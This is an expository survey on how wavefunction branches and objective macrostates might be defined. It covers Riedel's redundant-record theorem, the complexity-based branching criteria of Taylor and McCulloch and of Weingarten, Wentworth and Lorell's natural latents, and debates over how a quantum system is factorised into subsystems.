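Riedel (2017), in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, considers a state |ψ⟩ at a single moment. Let F and F′ be two regions with no sites in common. An observable on F has a projection Πᵢ(F) for each of its values i, and an observable on F′ has projections Πᵢ(F′). Each of the two observables records the other if, for every i,

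Πᵢ(F)|ψ⟩ = Πᵢ(F′)|ψ⟩.

Keeping only the part of the state in which F reads i gives the same vector as keeping only the part in which F′ reads i. That vector is the branch |ψᵢ⟩. Anyone who measures one region therefore knows what the other would read. The relation is symmetric, so it doesn't single out either region as "the system" or "the environment".

For example, three qubits in the state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2 hold three records of "0 or 1". Projecting any one qubit onto 0 leaves |000⟩/√2. Riedel calls the number of such records the redundancy. His records are exact, whereas the R_δ of quantum Darwinism allows each fragment a small information deficit δ.

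Several observables are compatible if |ψ⟩ can be written as a sum of branches such that every record of every observable has a definite value in each branch. If such a decomposition exists, it is unique and its branches are orthogonal. No single region has to hold records of every observable.

### Why many records are not enough

Two observables can be incompatible even when each has several records. The simplest case is the Bell pair, the entangled pair of qubits from earlier sections. Its state can be written equally well in terms of 0 and 1 or of + and −, so the 0/1 observable and the +/− observable each have two records, one on each qubit. But no state of a qubit has a definite value of both.

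A third qubit breaks the tie. The three-qubit state above, called a GHZ state after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger, can also be written as

½(|+++⟩ + |+−−⟩ + |−+−⟩ + |−−+⟩).

If the first qubit is measured as +, the second is equally likely to be + or −, so no single qubit reveals the sign of another. The first qubit's sign is recorded elsewhere only in the other two together, which match if the first is + and differ if it is −. "0 or 1" therefore has three records, while "+ or −" has only two, one in a single qubit and one in the remaining pair. Adding more qubits gives "0 or 1" more records but leaves "+ or −" with two, because the second record must include every qubit except the first.

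It would be natural to conclude that three records are enough to single out an observable. The Shor code, which the mathematician Peter Shor devised to protect a qubit from errors, is a counterexample. Arrange nine qubits in three rows of three and, leaving out an overall numerical factor, put them in the state

α(|000⟩ + |111⟩)(|000⟩ + |111⟩)(|000⟩ + |111⟩) + β(|000⟩ − |111⟩)(|000⟩ − |111⟩)(|000⟩ − |111⟩),

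where each bracket describes one row. A measurement on any one row can reveal whether the sign in the brackets is plus or minus, so the sign has three records.

Multiplying out the brackets gives terms in which each row is either all 0s or all 1s, so the three columns are identical. Terms with an even number of 1s in a column have amplitude α + β, and terms with an odd number have amplitude α − β. Anyone who holds a single column can therefore find out whether the number is even or odd, so this parity also has three records. But sign and parity are related in the same way as "0 or 1" and "+ or −", so measuring the sign on one row destroys the information about parity in every column.

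A larger grid with M rows and M′ columns has M records of the sign and M′ records of the parity. Both numbers can be arbitrarily large, so no minimum number of records will guarantee compatibility. In quantum Darwinism, the proof that two observables with many records must commute relies on reading them from separate fragments, which is impossible here because every row crosses every column.

### The theorem about pair-covering

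Riedel's condition excludes this kind of overlap. One observable pair-covers another if the regions of two of its records together overlap every record of the other. In the Shor code, sign and parity pair-cover each other, since even a single row overlaps every column. In the GHZ state, the first two qubits hold records of "0 or 1" and together overlap both records of "+ or −". By the theorem, if no observable in a set of redundantly recorded observables pair-covers another, they are all compatible and define one joint set of branches.

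The proof needs only two facts. A projection that acts directly on |ψ⟩ gives the same result for every record of the same observable, and projections on separate regions commute. Let A(F) be the projection for some value of observable a on region F, and B(G) the projection for some value of observable b on region G. Take any other records of the two, on F′ and G′. Since a doesn't pair-cover b, there is a record of b on some region K that overlaps neither F nor F′. Then

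A(F)B(G)|ψ⟩ = A(F)B(K)|ψ⟩ = B(K)A(F)|ψ⟩ = B(K)A(F′)|ψ⟩ = A(F′)B(K)|ψ⟩ = A(F′)B(G′)|ψ⟩.

The first, third and fifth steps replace one record with another, and the second and fourth swap projections on separate regions. The result therefore doesn't depend on which records one uses. It doesn't depend on the order of a and b either, because b has no pair of records that covers a, so one can always pick a record of a that doesn't overlap G. Riedel extends the argument to any number of observables by induction. Applying one projection for each observable then gives the branches.

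The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If a has records on three regions and b has records on two of the same three, then a pair-covers b, but the two are still compatible. Riedel also doesn't require the regions to be independent within a branch, as spectrum broadcast structure does, which is a considerable advantage because real regions always share some stray entanglement.

The records also explain why the branches behave like classical alternatives. If an experiment compares readings at N sites and an observable has more than N records, at least one record lies in a region the experiment doesn't touch. That record's projections commute with everything the experimenters do, so the interference terms between the branches are zero. The predicted result is then exactly the average over the branches, weighted by their probabilities. Riedel suggests that simulations could use this to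 follow a sample of branches instead of the whole wavefunction.

### A length scale for records

To apply the theorem, one has to compare every observable in the set with every other. Riedel looked for a test that each observable could pass on its own, and found one that depends on a distance ℓ. Consider all observables that have records on at least three regions, each at most ℓ across and all more than ℓ apart. A region that small can overlap only one of three regions that far apart, so two such regions leave at least one of the three free. None of these observables can pair-cover another, and they all define a single set of branches. (Riedel's wording allows regions that fit in a sphere of radius ℓ, but the proof requires a diameter of ℓ.)

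The Shor code fails this test because each column has to reach every row, so if the columns are at most ℓ across, the rows can't be more than ℓ apart. The Bell pair shows that two records would not be enough, however small and distant the regions are.

Some length scale is necessary because conflicting records can exist at different scales. Riedel gives the example of the state

(|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)|++…+⟩ + (|00…0⟩ − |11…1⟩)|−−…−⟩.

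Suppose the first group of qubits fills one small region and the qubits of the second group are far apart. Each qubit in the small region records "0 or 1", and each distant qubit records "+ or −". The small region as a whole also records "+ or −", and this record conflicts with the "0 or 1" records of the individual qubits inside the region.

The number of branches in the state depends on ℓ. If ℓ is less than the spacing between qubits in the small region, the region as a whole is too wide to count as a record. The other records are compatible and together define four branches. If ℓ is greater than the width of the region, the records of "0 or 1" are too close together to count, which leaves two branches.

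Riedel says that branches defined by such objective properties would exist "out there in the real world" and not just relative to some observer. Whether they would depends on what sets the length scale ℓ. He suggests that ℓ could be a correlation length of the state, which would keep the definition free of choices. He also suggests the greatest distance over which realistic observers can make measurements and, half seriously, the 20 cm or so of a human brain, but either of these would make the branches depend on the observers. He accepts that ℓ is unexplained and that a fundamental uniqueness theorem is still missing.

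The theorem also covers only exact records, and Riedel has not shown that the branches are stable against small errors. In 2025 he added that branches defined this way probably don't form a tree, in which each later branch descends from a single earlier one. They also would not reproduce the limited entanglement between distant regions that a classical-looking world seems to have.

Counting records doesn't show how permanent a branch is. Experimenters have made molecules containing about 10^4 protons and neutrons interfere with themselves, although in a sense each of those particles recorded the molecule's position. They could do this because the molecule's configurations at the two positions were simple and orderly. If the particles in each configuration had been thoroughly scrambled, the experiment would have been infeasible, even with the same number of records. This suggests measuring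 the separation between branches by how difficult it would be to recombine them.

### Branches that are easy to distinguish but hard to interfere

Taylor and McCulloch (2025), in *Wavefunction branching*, define branches by the number of gates, or elementary operations on one or two qubits, that an experimenter would need. Let |a⟩ and |b⟩ be two orthogonal components of a state, and let U be the overall effect of a sequence of gates. The distinguishability complexity C_D is the smallest number of gates for which

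|⟨a|U|a⟩ − ⟨b|U|b⟩| ≥ 2(1 − ε),

where ε is a small tolerance. A sequence that leaves |a⟩ alone and reverses the sign of |b⟩ satisfies this condition, and an experimenter can use it to find out which of the two components is present. The interference complexity C_I is the smallest number of gates for which

|⟨a|U|b⟩| + |⟨b|U|a⟩| ≥ 2ε,

which means that U at least slightly swaps the two components. Swapping matters because it leaves |a⟩ + |b⟩ unchanged and reverses the sign of |a⟩ − |b⟩. An experimenter who can swap the components can therefore tell these two superpositions apart, which is what detecting interference amounts to.

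A decomposition is good if C_I − C_D is much greater than 1 for every pair of components, meaning that detecting even faint interference between them is much harder than distinguishing them almost perfectly. The table below gives approximate values for the states discussed above and one more.

| Components | Gates to distinguish them | Gates to detect interference |
|---|---|---|
| GHZ state of N qubits, all 0s and all 1s | 1 | N |
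| All 0s and a random state of N qubits | a fixed number | exponential in N |
| Shor code with M rows and M′ columns, by sign | M′ | M |
| Shor code with M rows and M′ columns, by parity | M | M′ |

The Shor code shows what the new definition adds. On a grid of 1,000 rows and 3 columns, the sign has 1,000 records and the parity has 3, so both are redundant. However, the experimenter needs only 3 gates to distinguish the signs but 1,000 to detect interference between them. Only the sign therefore defines good branches on this grid, and on a square grid neither the sign nor the parity does.

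Taylor and McCulloch call the GHZ state a borderline case because detecting interference requires many gates, but the gates are all identical and simple, and some measures of complexity would give them little weight. This fits Riedel's point about the molecules.

Taylor and McCulloch describe good branches as the opposite of good error-correcting codes. A code protects the relative phase between its components, while the phase between good branches is easy to destroy. About C_D stray gates are enough to scramble it, but measuring it takes at least C_I correct ones. An experimenter who constantly corrected errors might still measure the phase. To rule that out, Taylor and McCulloch propose the stricter condition that C_I should exceed an exponential function of C_D.

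### Whether such branches last

The definition is useful only if good branches stay good as the state evolves. Taylor and McCulloch argue that they do, based on Adam Brown and Leonard Susskind's conjectured "second law of quantum complexity." Under this conjecture, the number of gates needed to turn an initial state into its later version almost always grows until it is exponentially large. C_I and C_D should both grow too, and whichever is already larger should grow at least as fast, so the gap between them would not close for an extremely long time.

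They also show, without relying on the conjecture, that if the initial state had little entanglement, undoing the evolution takes at least about C_I gates. So when branches are hard to interfere, the evolution that produced them is hard to reverse. Riedel considers this link to irreversibility an improvement on his own theorem, which has no such link.

Conserved quantities strengthen the case, and here the complexity approach comes close to Gell-Mann and Hartle's. Suppose two branches differ in a conserved quantity, such as energy. A simple operation that distinguishes them by this quantity today will still do so later, because the quantity doesn't change. C_D therefore stops growing. The same operation can't turn one energy into another, so it doesn't help swap the branches, and C_I continues to grow.

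In chaotic systems, states of nearly the same energy are usually hard to distinguish by any local measurement. Taylor and McCulloch therefore expect the first branches to separate widely different energies, and later branches to separate closer ones. They suggest that densities which vary slowly in large enough volumes should behave similarly. These are the variables of Gell-Mann and Hartle's fluid description, but so far the argument is only heuristic.

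### Two good decompositions of one state

Taylor and McCulloch had hoped that different good decompositions of the same state would always fit together. Their own counterexample begins with a Bell pair. One qubit stays isolated while the other interacts with a large environment that scrambles it thoroughly. The result is

(|0⟩|η₀⟩ + |1⟩|η₁⟩)/√2 = (|+⟩|η₊⟩ + |−⟩|η₋⟩)/√2,

where the |η⟩ states are complicated states of the environment together with the scrambled qubit. The isolated qubit makes it easy to distinguish 0 from 1, and just as easy to distinguish + from −. The scrambling makes interference hard to detect in both cases. Both decompositions are good, but they are as incompatible as the two descriptions of the original pair.

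Requiring redundant records would exclude this case, since only one small part of the state holds a readily accessible record. But Taylor and McCulloch are reluctant to add that requirement, because a stricter condition would produce fewer branches, each with more entanglement, perhaps too much to look classical. They report that Riedel himself argued against requiring redundant records on these grounds in 2024, and favoured a broader notion of branches that need not single out a unique basis.

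Anyone who wants objective macrostates faces a trade-off. Redundant records explain how multiple observers can agree about a branch, but there may be too few such records to divide the wavefunction into classical-looking pieces. Without redundancy, there may be enough branches, but the state no longer determines which ones.

### Minimising complexity plus entropy

Weingarten (2021), in *Macroscopic Reality from Quantum Complexity*, objects to any account that leaves the branches approximate. Decoherence theory doesn't specify how much entanglement with the environment it takes to split a state, or exactly when the split occurs. Weingarten concludes that such branches can't by themselves be macroscopic reality, and looks for a rule that defines the branches exactly at every instant.

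His rule compares all the ways of dividing a state into orthogonal branches |ψᵢ⟩ with probabilities pᵢ and chooses the one with the lowest value of

Q = Σ pᵢCᵢ² − b Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Cᵢ is the complexity of branch i, measured by the least amount of interaction between neighbouring sites that could produce it from an unentangled state. Entanglement over long distances requires a lot of this interaction, so it makes a branch more complex. The second term is b times the Shannon entropy of the branches. Dividing a state more finely can reduce the complexity, but it raises the entropy, and b sets how much weight that increase gets.

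Suppose a state consists of m equally likely components, none of which is entangled. If it doesn't split, its entropy is zero and Q = C², where C is the complexity of the whole. If it splits completely, the complexities are zero and Q = b ln m. Splitting gives the lower Q when C² exceeds b ln m, which is about 2.1b for 8 components.

Weingarten proves, for a class of entangled states of several particles, that C grows as the square root of the volume V over which each particle's wavefunction is spread. Since C² is then proportional to V, b has units of volume and sets roughly how large an entangled state can become before it splits. If b is too small, atoms and other bound objects break up into unrecognisable fragments, and if it is too large, the universe never splits.

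*Hidden Variable Quantum Mechanics from Branching from Quantum Complexity* (2018) gave an earlier version of the rule that used the average complexity instead of its square. Squares work better because they add for distant, unentangled regions, as entropies do, so each region branches independently. *Vacuum Branching, Dark Energy, Dark Matter* (2023) keeps the same kind of trade-off and the threshold b.

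In Weingarten's theory only one branch is real, and at each split Born's rule gives the probabilities of its possible successors. The theory adds branching without altering the Schrödinger equation, so experiments that look for a physical collapse of the wavefunction should find nothing. This makes the theory difficult to test, because the only evidence for the parameter b would be whether human observers register a definite outcome.

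Weingarten's proposal also allows branching without records. In one of his examples, an isolated pair of particles drifts through empty space while the wavefunction of its centre of mass spreads. After a time that depends on b, the state branches, even though nothing outside the pair has recorded where it is. Riedel points out that correlations within a branch probably can't extend much beyond the length associated with b, which may conflict with experiments that observe interference over long distances.

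### What the definitions have yet to recover

In 2025 Riedel compared the two complexity-based definitions and favoured neither outright. He considers Taylor and McCulloch's criterion better motivated physically, because it concerns what an experimenter could do. But the criterion doesn't select even an approximately unique decomposition. It also depends on the tolerance ε, and so far it applies only to a fixed grid of sites, with no relativistic version.

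Weingarten's definition gives a unique answer once b is fixed, and he has worked out a relativistic version. Riedel worries that minimising Q gives a sharp answer for a process that is really gradual, since interference normally fades smoothly. He also thinks that changing b probably does more than make the same branches coarser or finer, whereas merging macrostates only changes the level of detail. Different values of b might therefore give branches that differ in other ways too.

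Nobody has shown that either definition recovers hydrodynamic variables, the local averages that Gell-Mann and Hartle use. This is the most important gap for the question of macrostates, because a rule could produce orthogonal branches that never recombine and still not give a gas a definite density in each part of its container. The definitions are also hard to check numerically, because calculating quantum complexity is infeasible for most states.

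In *Emergent classicality and wavefunction branching in an isolated quantum many-body system* (2026), Riedel and three colleagues instead chose a macroscopic variable first and then tested whether the wavefunction branches accordingly. Their system is the chaotic spinning top described in the previous section, and the variable is the total spin of all its qubits. The different ways the qubits can combine to give that total act as its environment. Four of the qubits start in pairs whose spins cancel, and no measurement of the total spin can reveal which qubits are paired. In their simulations of branching with 100 qubits, the total spin has 97 independent states and the environment has 4,850.

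Weak random interactions make the hidden arrangement change in a way that depends on the direction of the total spin. Two different histories of the total spin therefore lead to different arrangements, which serve as records of the past. The overlap between these records falls exponentially as the difference between the histories accumulates. Without the random interactions, the overlap stays at 1 and the histories interfere. The interaction strength needed for classical behaviour falls roughly as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of qubits, so a very large system needs only very weak random interactions.

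The model tests the locality-based programme only indirectly. Every qubit can interact with every other, so the model has no notion of nearby places. The records are spread over all the qubits, whereas Riedel's theorem requires them to be in separate regions. The total spin also appears in the equations that define the model, so nobody had to discover it from the wavefunction. Riedel and his colleagues propose studying models with local interactions next, and expect the macroscopic variables there to be densities averaged over regions of space.

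## The view that redundant information defines objective abstractions

Redundancy is also central to a theory of concepts developed outside quantum physics by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of minds, placed in the same environment, tend to form the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which disputes the hypothesis, describes such concepts as relatively low-dimensional summaries that capture information relevant for prediction. A coarse-graining of a gas is a summary of this kind. If the hypothesis is right, the environment determines much of what seemed to be the describer's choice.

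Wentworth and David Lorell are partly motivated by the problem of translating between human and AI concepts, but their mathematics applies to any two agents that assign probabilities. In *Natural Latents* they point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. Someone with no prior assumptions about which images belong together would have to be told, for every one of them, whether it shows an apple. A child must therefore do nearly all the work of distinguishing apples from other things before hearing the word.

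Agreement among people is good evidence that something limits which concepts they form, but it doesn't show that the environment does. Human brains share many built-in biases, so this agreement is only weak evidence that a very different mind would form the same concepts.

### Information that survives over distance

One of Wentworth's early mathematical results on the subject was the Telephone theorem of 2021, named after the game in which people whisper a message along a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on its later versions, each of which depends only on the one before. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can never rise as n grows, and it can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. The loss at each step is

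I(M₀:Mₙ) − I(M₀:Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀:Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁).

The right side is what Mₙ would still reveal about the original to someone who already has Mₙ₊₁. Once this is close to zero, successive versions support nearly the same conclusions about M₀. In the limit, some function of each version equals some function of the next,

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁),

and only the information in these matching functions gets through. In a physical system the "messages" could be successive layers of air around a hot toaster, or snapshots of a system at successive times.

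The match need not be perfect at any finite step. Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to the length of an old one, each with a random error of typical size σ, discards the old piece, and then does the same with each new piece. After ten rounds, the typical error along a single line of copies is about 3.2σ. But the information survives because many copies carry it. The average length of all 1,024 pieces in the tenth round has a typical error slightly below σ, and further rounds never push it above σ.

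### Wentworth's gear

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth starts from redundancy. His main example is a gear spinning in a gearbox. The gear's rotation speed is a good abstraction because one can estimate it by averaging the motion of the atoms in any small patch, then use it to predict how any other patch moves. One cannot work out the velocity of a single atom from a distant patch.

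Wentworth imagines patches of about a hundred atoms, which is probably too few. If a steel gear 10 cm across turns 50 times a second, its rim moves at about 16 metres per second. At room temperature, the average velocity of a hundred iron atoms fluctuates by about 21 metres per second, so thermal motion would hide the rotation. In a cube 30 nanometres wide, which holds about two million atoms, the fluctuation is only about 1% of the rim's speed. Whether the rotation is redundant therefore depends on the size of the parts.

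Wentworth defines redundant information as the information about variables' starting values that remains in their final values after many rounds of resampling. Each round replaces the value of one randomly chosen variable with a new value drawn from its probability distribution given all the others.

Suppose the variables are a coin flip and a written note of the result. If the note is always right, each variable can be recovered exactly from the other, so resampling loses no information. If the note is wrong 10% of the time, the latest value after ten resamplings agrees with the original note only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

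Information lasts longer when there are more variables. If the variables are a stick's length and n noisy measurements of it, their average drifts over T rounds of resampling by an amount proportional to √(T/n). The average is nearly conserved only while T is much smaller than n, so whether it is conserved in the limit depends on the order in which T and n go to infinity. Wentworth set this difficulty aside and aimed for "physics-level rigor".

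His main claim is that if each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours, then variables far apart are independent given the information that resampling conserves. In the gear, once the rotation is known, the rattling of one piece of metal gives no information about the rattling of a distant piece. The Telephone theorem needed a choice of layers, and different choices could give different summaries, whereas resampling gives one summary that works for every choice.

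Wentworth concluded that one part of his hypothesis was "basically proven": all the information relevant far away fits in a summary of much lower dimension than the system. However, the argument doesn't address the summary's dimension, and he later accepted that the claim was too strong. Infinite distance is also a poor model of ordinary concepts. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase information about the rotation long before it reached another galaxy.

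### Mediation and redundancy

The definition of a natural latent does not need the infinite limits. A latent variable, or latent, is a variable that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain its observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that the agent can observe, and let Λ be a latent. Wentworth and Lorell impose two conditions on Λ.

The mediation condition requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given Λ:

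P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Its error, ε_med, is how far the actual distribution is from one that satisfies the condition, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two parts, this is the mutual information I(X₁:X₂ | Λ), the information each part still carries about the other once Λ is known.

The redundancy condition requires each part to determine Λ on its own. Its error, ε_red, is an upper limit on the uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing either part:

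H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, exactly or within small errors. Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. A constant is perfectly redundant, since nobody needs data to know its value, but it explains no correlations. X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, because someone who knows X₁ can't learn more about it from X₂, but it usually isn't redundant, because X₂ usually doesn't determine it.

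The four-particle box provides an exact example. Suppose exactly two particles are on the left and all six such arrangements are equally likely. Let X₁ be the positions of the two red particles and X₂ the positions of the two blue ones. The number of red particles on the left is then a natural latent. We can count it directly from X₁, or work it out from X₂ by subtracting the number of blue particles on the left from two. If the number is 0 or 2, it fixes every position. If it is 1, one red and one blue particle are on the left, and all four possible pairs are equally likely, so knowing which red particle is on the left doesn't help predict which blue one is.

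### Why every mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem of *Natural Latents* concerns two latents, each of which may satisfy only one condition. If Λ mediates between the parts and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′, up to an error of

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ can share information only through Λ. Since each of them reveals Λ′, they share the information about Λ′, so Λ must contain it.

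Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, but for two parts a short calculation is enough. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into what X₁ would remove and what would remain:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′:X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁).

The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines Λ′. For the other term, note that X₂ also nearly determines Λ′. So Λ′ can reveal little more about X₁ than X₂ does:

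I(Λ′:X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂:X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.

Adding the two limits gives the bound.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it can play either role in the theorem. It is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. Two exact natural latents for the same parts determine each other and can differ only in how they label their values. If the conditions hold with small errors, the uncertainty about either latent given the other is also small.

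Small uncertainty in this sense means that one variable is a function of the other with high probability, though *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* makes no claim about this. The best guess at a variable is wrong with a probability of at most half the remaining entropy in bits, so if 0.1 bits remain, the best guess is right at least 95% of the time.

### Translation between two agents

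Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is a natural latent, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, because hers is redundant.

No other kind of latent gives the same guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each mediates. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

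The guarantee holds in only one direction. Suppose Alice tracks the number of red particles on the left and Bob tracks the position of each red particle. She can calculate her number from his description, but he can't recover the positions from her number, so he may have concepts that she lacks.

The theory also concerns only information, not the effort of extracting it. In a long 2023 critique of Wentworth's programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner gave the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, as in cryptography. The input and output contain the same information, but someone who has only the output can't in practice find the input. Two agents could likewise have equivalent concepts that neither could translate in practice. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to address how minds represent abstractions. The 2025 theorem still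 doesn't, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents must do the hard work of finding which words refer to which latents.

### The coin example

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the error bound with an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. Before the flips, all biases from 0 to 1 are equally likely. For each batch she computes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often.

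The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median is almost redundant, since both batches usually have the same median, though they may differ when the bias is close to one half. The uncertainty about the first batch's median after seeing the second batch averages 0.058 bits. A rough check gives nearly the same figure, because 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain, by up to one bit, for about 6% of the possible biases.

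With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts, and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. Even if one knows that heads came up more often, 900 heads in the first batch strongly suggests about 900 in the second. The bias is the better candidate, but neither batch reveals it exactly, so one has to round it. Dividing the range into ten equal intervals gives a redundancy error of roughly 0.3 bits and a mediation error of roughly 0.9 bits, while the two batches share about 3.9 bits in total. Narrower intervals reduce the mediation error but increase the redundancy error. More flips don't remove this tradeoff, because larger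 batches also share finer detail about the bias. The bias is therefore a natural latent only in a fairly loose sense, although the errors become small relative to the total shared information when the batches are very large.

### What the guarantee assumes

The two agents must first agree on their predictions. In the box, the number of red particles on the left was a natural latent only because both agents knew that two of the four particles were on the left. If they had instead considered all 16 arrangements equally likely, the red and blue positions would have been independent, and only a constant would have been a natural latent. Which variables are natural latents therefore depends on what the agents know as well as on the physical state.

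The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, and each agent's latent must account for all the dependence between those parts. The second requirement is hard for a limited mind to meet. If Bob's concepts leave some correlations unexplained, his ε_med grows and the guarantee weakens.

Even when the agents meet all three requirements, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the parts are independent given that shared value. For example, there is no exact natural latent if we cut the box into four parts, one for each particle, while keeping two particles on the left. Any two particles can be on the same side or on opposite sides, so only a constant satisfies the redundancy condition. But the positions of three particles determine the fourth, so the particles aren't independent and a constant doesn't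 mediate.

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier worked with a weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy. Neither part needs to determine the latent, but once you have observed either part, you can learn nothing more about the latent from the other. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If you can learn everything about the temperature from the mirror that you could from your skin, and vice versa, the temperature is a stochastic natural latent, even though you still don't know its exact value. The corresponding deterministic latent is roughly whether the temperature is in the range at which the mirror fogs. The example works only if goose pimples appear or disappear at about the same temperature as the fog.

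Stochastic latents are easier to find in data than deterministic ones, but their guarantees are much less satisfying, according to Wentworth and Lorell's notes on *Natural Latents*. The two kinds would be interchangeable for many purposes if every approximate stochastic natural latent implied a deterministic one with comparable errors. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of this implication in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. A new proof followed in August 2026. The translation theorem doesn't depend on either proof, since it starts from a deterministic latent.

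### The choice of parts

Chan, Lang and Jenner's most important objection for macrostates is that all of Wentworth's definitions depend on which variables one starts with. Suppose two particles on a line are always either both to the right of zero or both to the left. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector from one particle to the other. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. They saw no theory that would determine which description is right.

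Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some descriptions because interactions are local, so a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space is a poor starting point. The labels given to states within a patch don't matter, since mediation and redundancy don't depend on them. Jenner still considered the centre of mass a reasonable variable, and pointed out that many local changes of description, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can combine into a change that isn't local.

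By 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had made the division into parts an explicit assumption. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, but the theorem doesn't require this. Riedel's definition of branches also begins with a division, into local sites, so the two approaches share this assumption as well as the emphasis on redundancy. Stating the assumption makes the theorem clearer but doesn't answer the objection, because the theorem gives no reason to prefer one division to another.

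Much depends on the cut, as we can see in the box with two particles on the left, where particles 1 and 2 are red and 3 and 4 are blue.

| Parts | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|
| Red particles; blue particles | Number of red particles on the left |
| Particles 1 and 3; particles 2 and 4 | How many of particles 1 and 3 are on the left |
| Four single particles | None |
| Contents of the left half; contents of the right half | The exact arrangement |

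The last row uses the spatial cut that Wentworth favours in his reply, and it yields the microstate, because anyone who knows which particles are on the left also knows which are on the right. In a real gas, which has far more particles and regions, one small region gives much less information about another. Wentworth and Lorell expect the natural latent there to be temperature.

Different ways of dividing the world into pieces can each yield legitimate concepts, however. Wentworth and Lorell accept that different latents are natural over different pieces. A cat's genome is a natural latent across the cells of that cat, while the general features of cats are a natural latent across many cats. Two agents who look at the same pieces can agree on each latent, which makes natural latents intersubjective among such agents. But the latents still depend on the agents' choice of pieces unless something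 else determines the pieces.

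## The view that the classical variables are assumed, not derived

Natural latents depend on how an agent divides the world into parts, and the quantum proposals also depend on a division. Einselection needs a system and an environment, quantum Darwinism needs separate fragments of the environment, and Riedel's branches need local sites. Sceptics argue that these divisions already assume the classical world that the theory is supposed to derive. They object similarly to assumptions about the initial state of the environment and about what observers must know, and some doubt that agreement among observers is enough for objectivity.

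### One state, entangled or not

The possible state vectors of a quantum system make up its Hilbert space. A factorisation, also called a tensor product structure, divides this space into subsystems. A four-dimensional space can be divided into two qubits in infinitely many ways.

Start with the usual two qubits and consider the four states (|00⟩ ± |11⟩)/√2 and (|01⟩ ± |10⟩)/√2. Two facts identify each of them: whether the two readings are the same or different, and whether the sign is plus or minus. We can treat these two facts as the values of two new qubits. In the new terms,

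(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 = |same⟩|plus⟩,

so the standard example of an entangled state is a product of two separate states. The reverse happens to (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, in which the old qubits are not entangled. It becomes

½(|same⟩|plus⟩ + |same⟩|minus⟩ + |different⟩|plus⟩ − |different⟩|minus⟩),

in which the new qubits are as entangled as two qubits can be.

Whether a process causes decoherence depends on the factorisation. The simplest model of a measurement turns (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. In the old factorisation, this entangles the first qubit with the second, and the first loses its interference. In the new one, the same process disentangles two qubits, and each regains its interference.

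Kastner (2014), in *'Einselection' of Pointer Observables*, reports that Paolo Zanardi concluded in 2001 that, in general, whether a system is entangled depends on how one observes it. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, counts the ways to factorise a system into qubits. Apart from an overall phase, a change of basis for two qubits has 15 adjustable parameters. Six of them only relabel the states of one qubit or the other, which leaves a nine-parameter family of different factorisations. For ten qubits, the family has 1,048,545 parameters. The factorisations differ in more than notation, because for any two of them there is some state that is entangled in one and a product in the other.

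Reduced states, pointer states and redundancy are defined only after someone has chosen how to factorise the Hilbert space into subsystems. *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity* quotes Zurek's 1998 admission that "it is far from clear how one can define systems" from the Hilbert space and Hamiltonian of everything.

### Whether the Hamiltonian fixes the parts

The best reply is that most factorisations make the laws of physics much more complicated. Suppose each of the old qubits sits in its own magnetic field and the two don't interact. The same Hamiltonian contains an interaction when it is rewritten in terms of "same or different" and "plus or minus". With many particles the contrast is much greater. The Hamiltonian of ordinary matter is a sum of terms that each involve only a few particles, but in a factorisation picked at random, nearly every term would involve nearly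 all the parts. We can therefore look for a factorisation in which the Hamiltonian is k-local, meaning each term acts on at most k subsystems.

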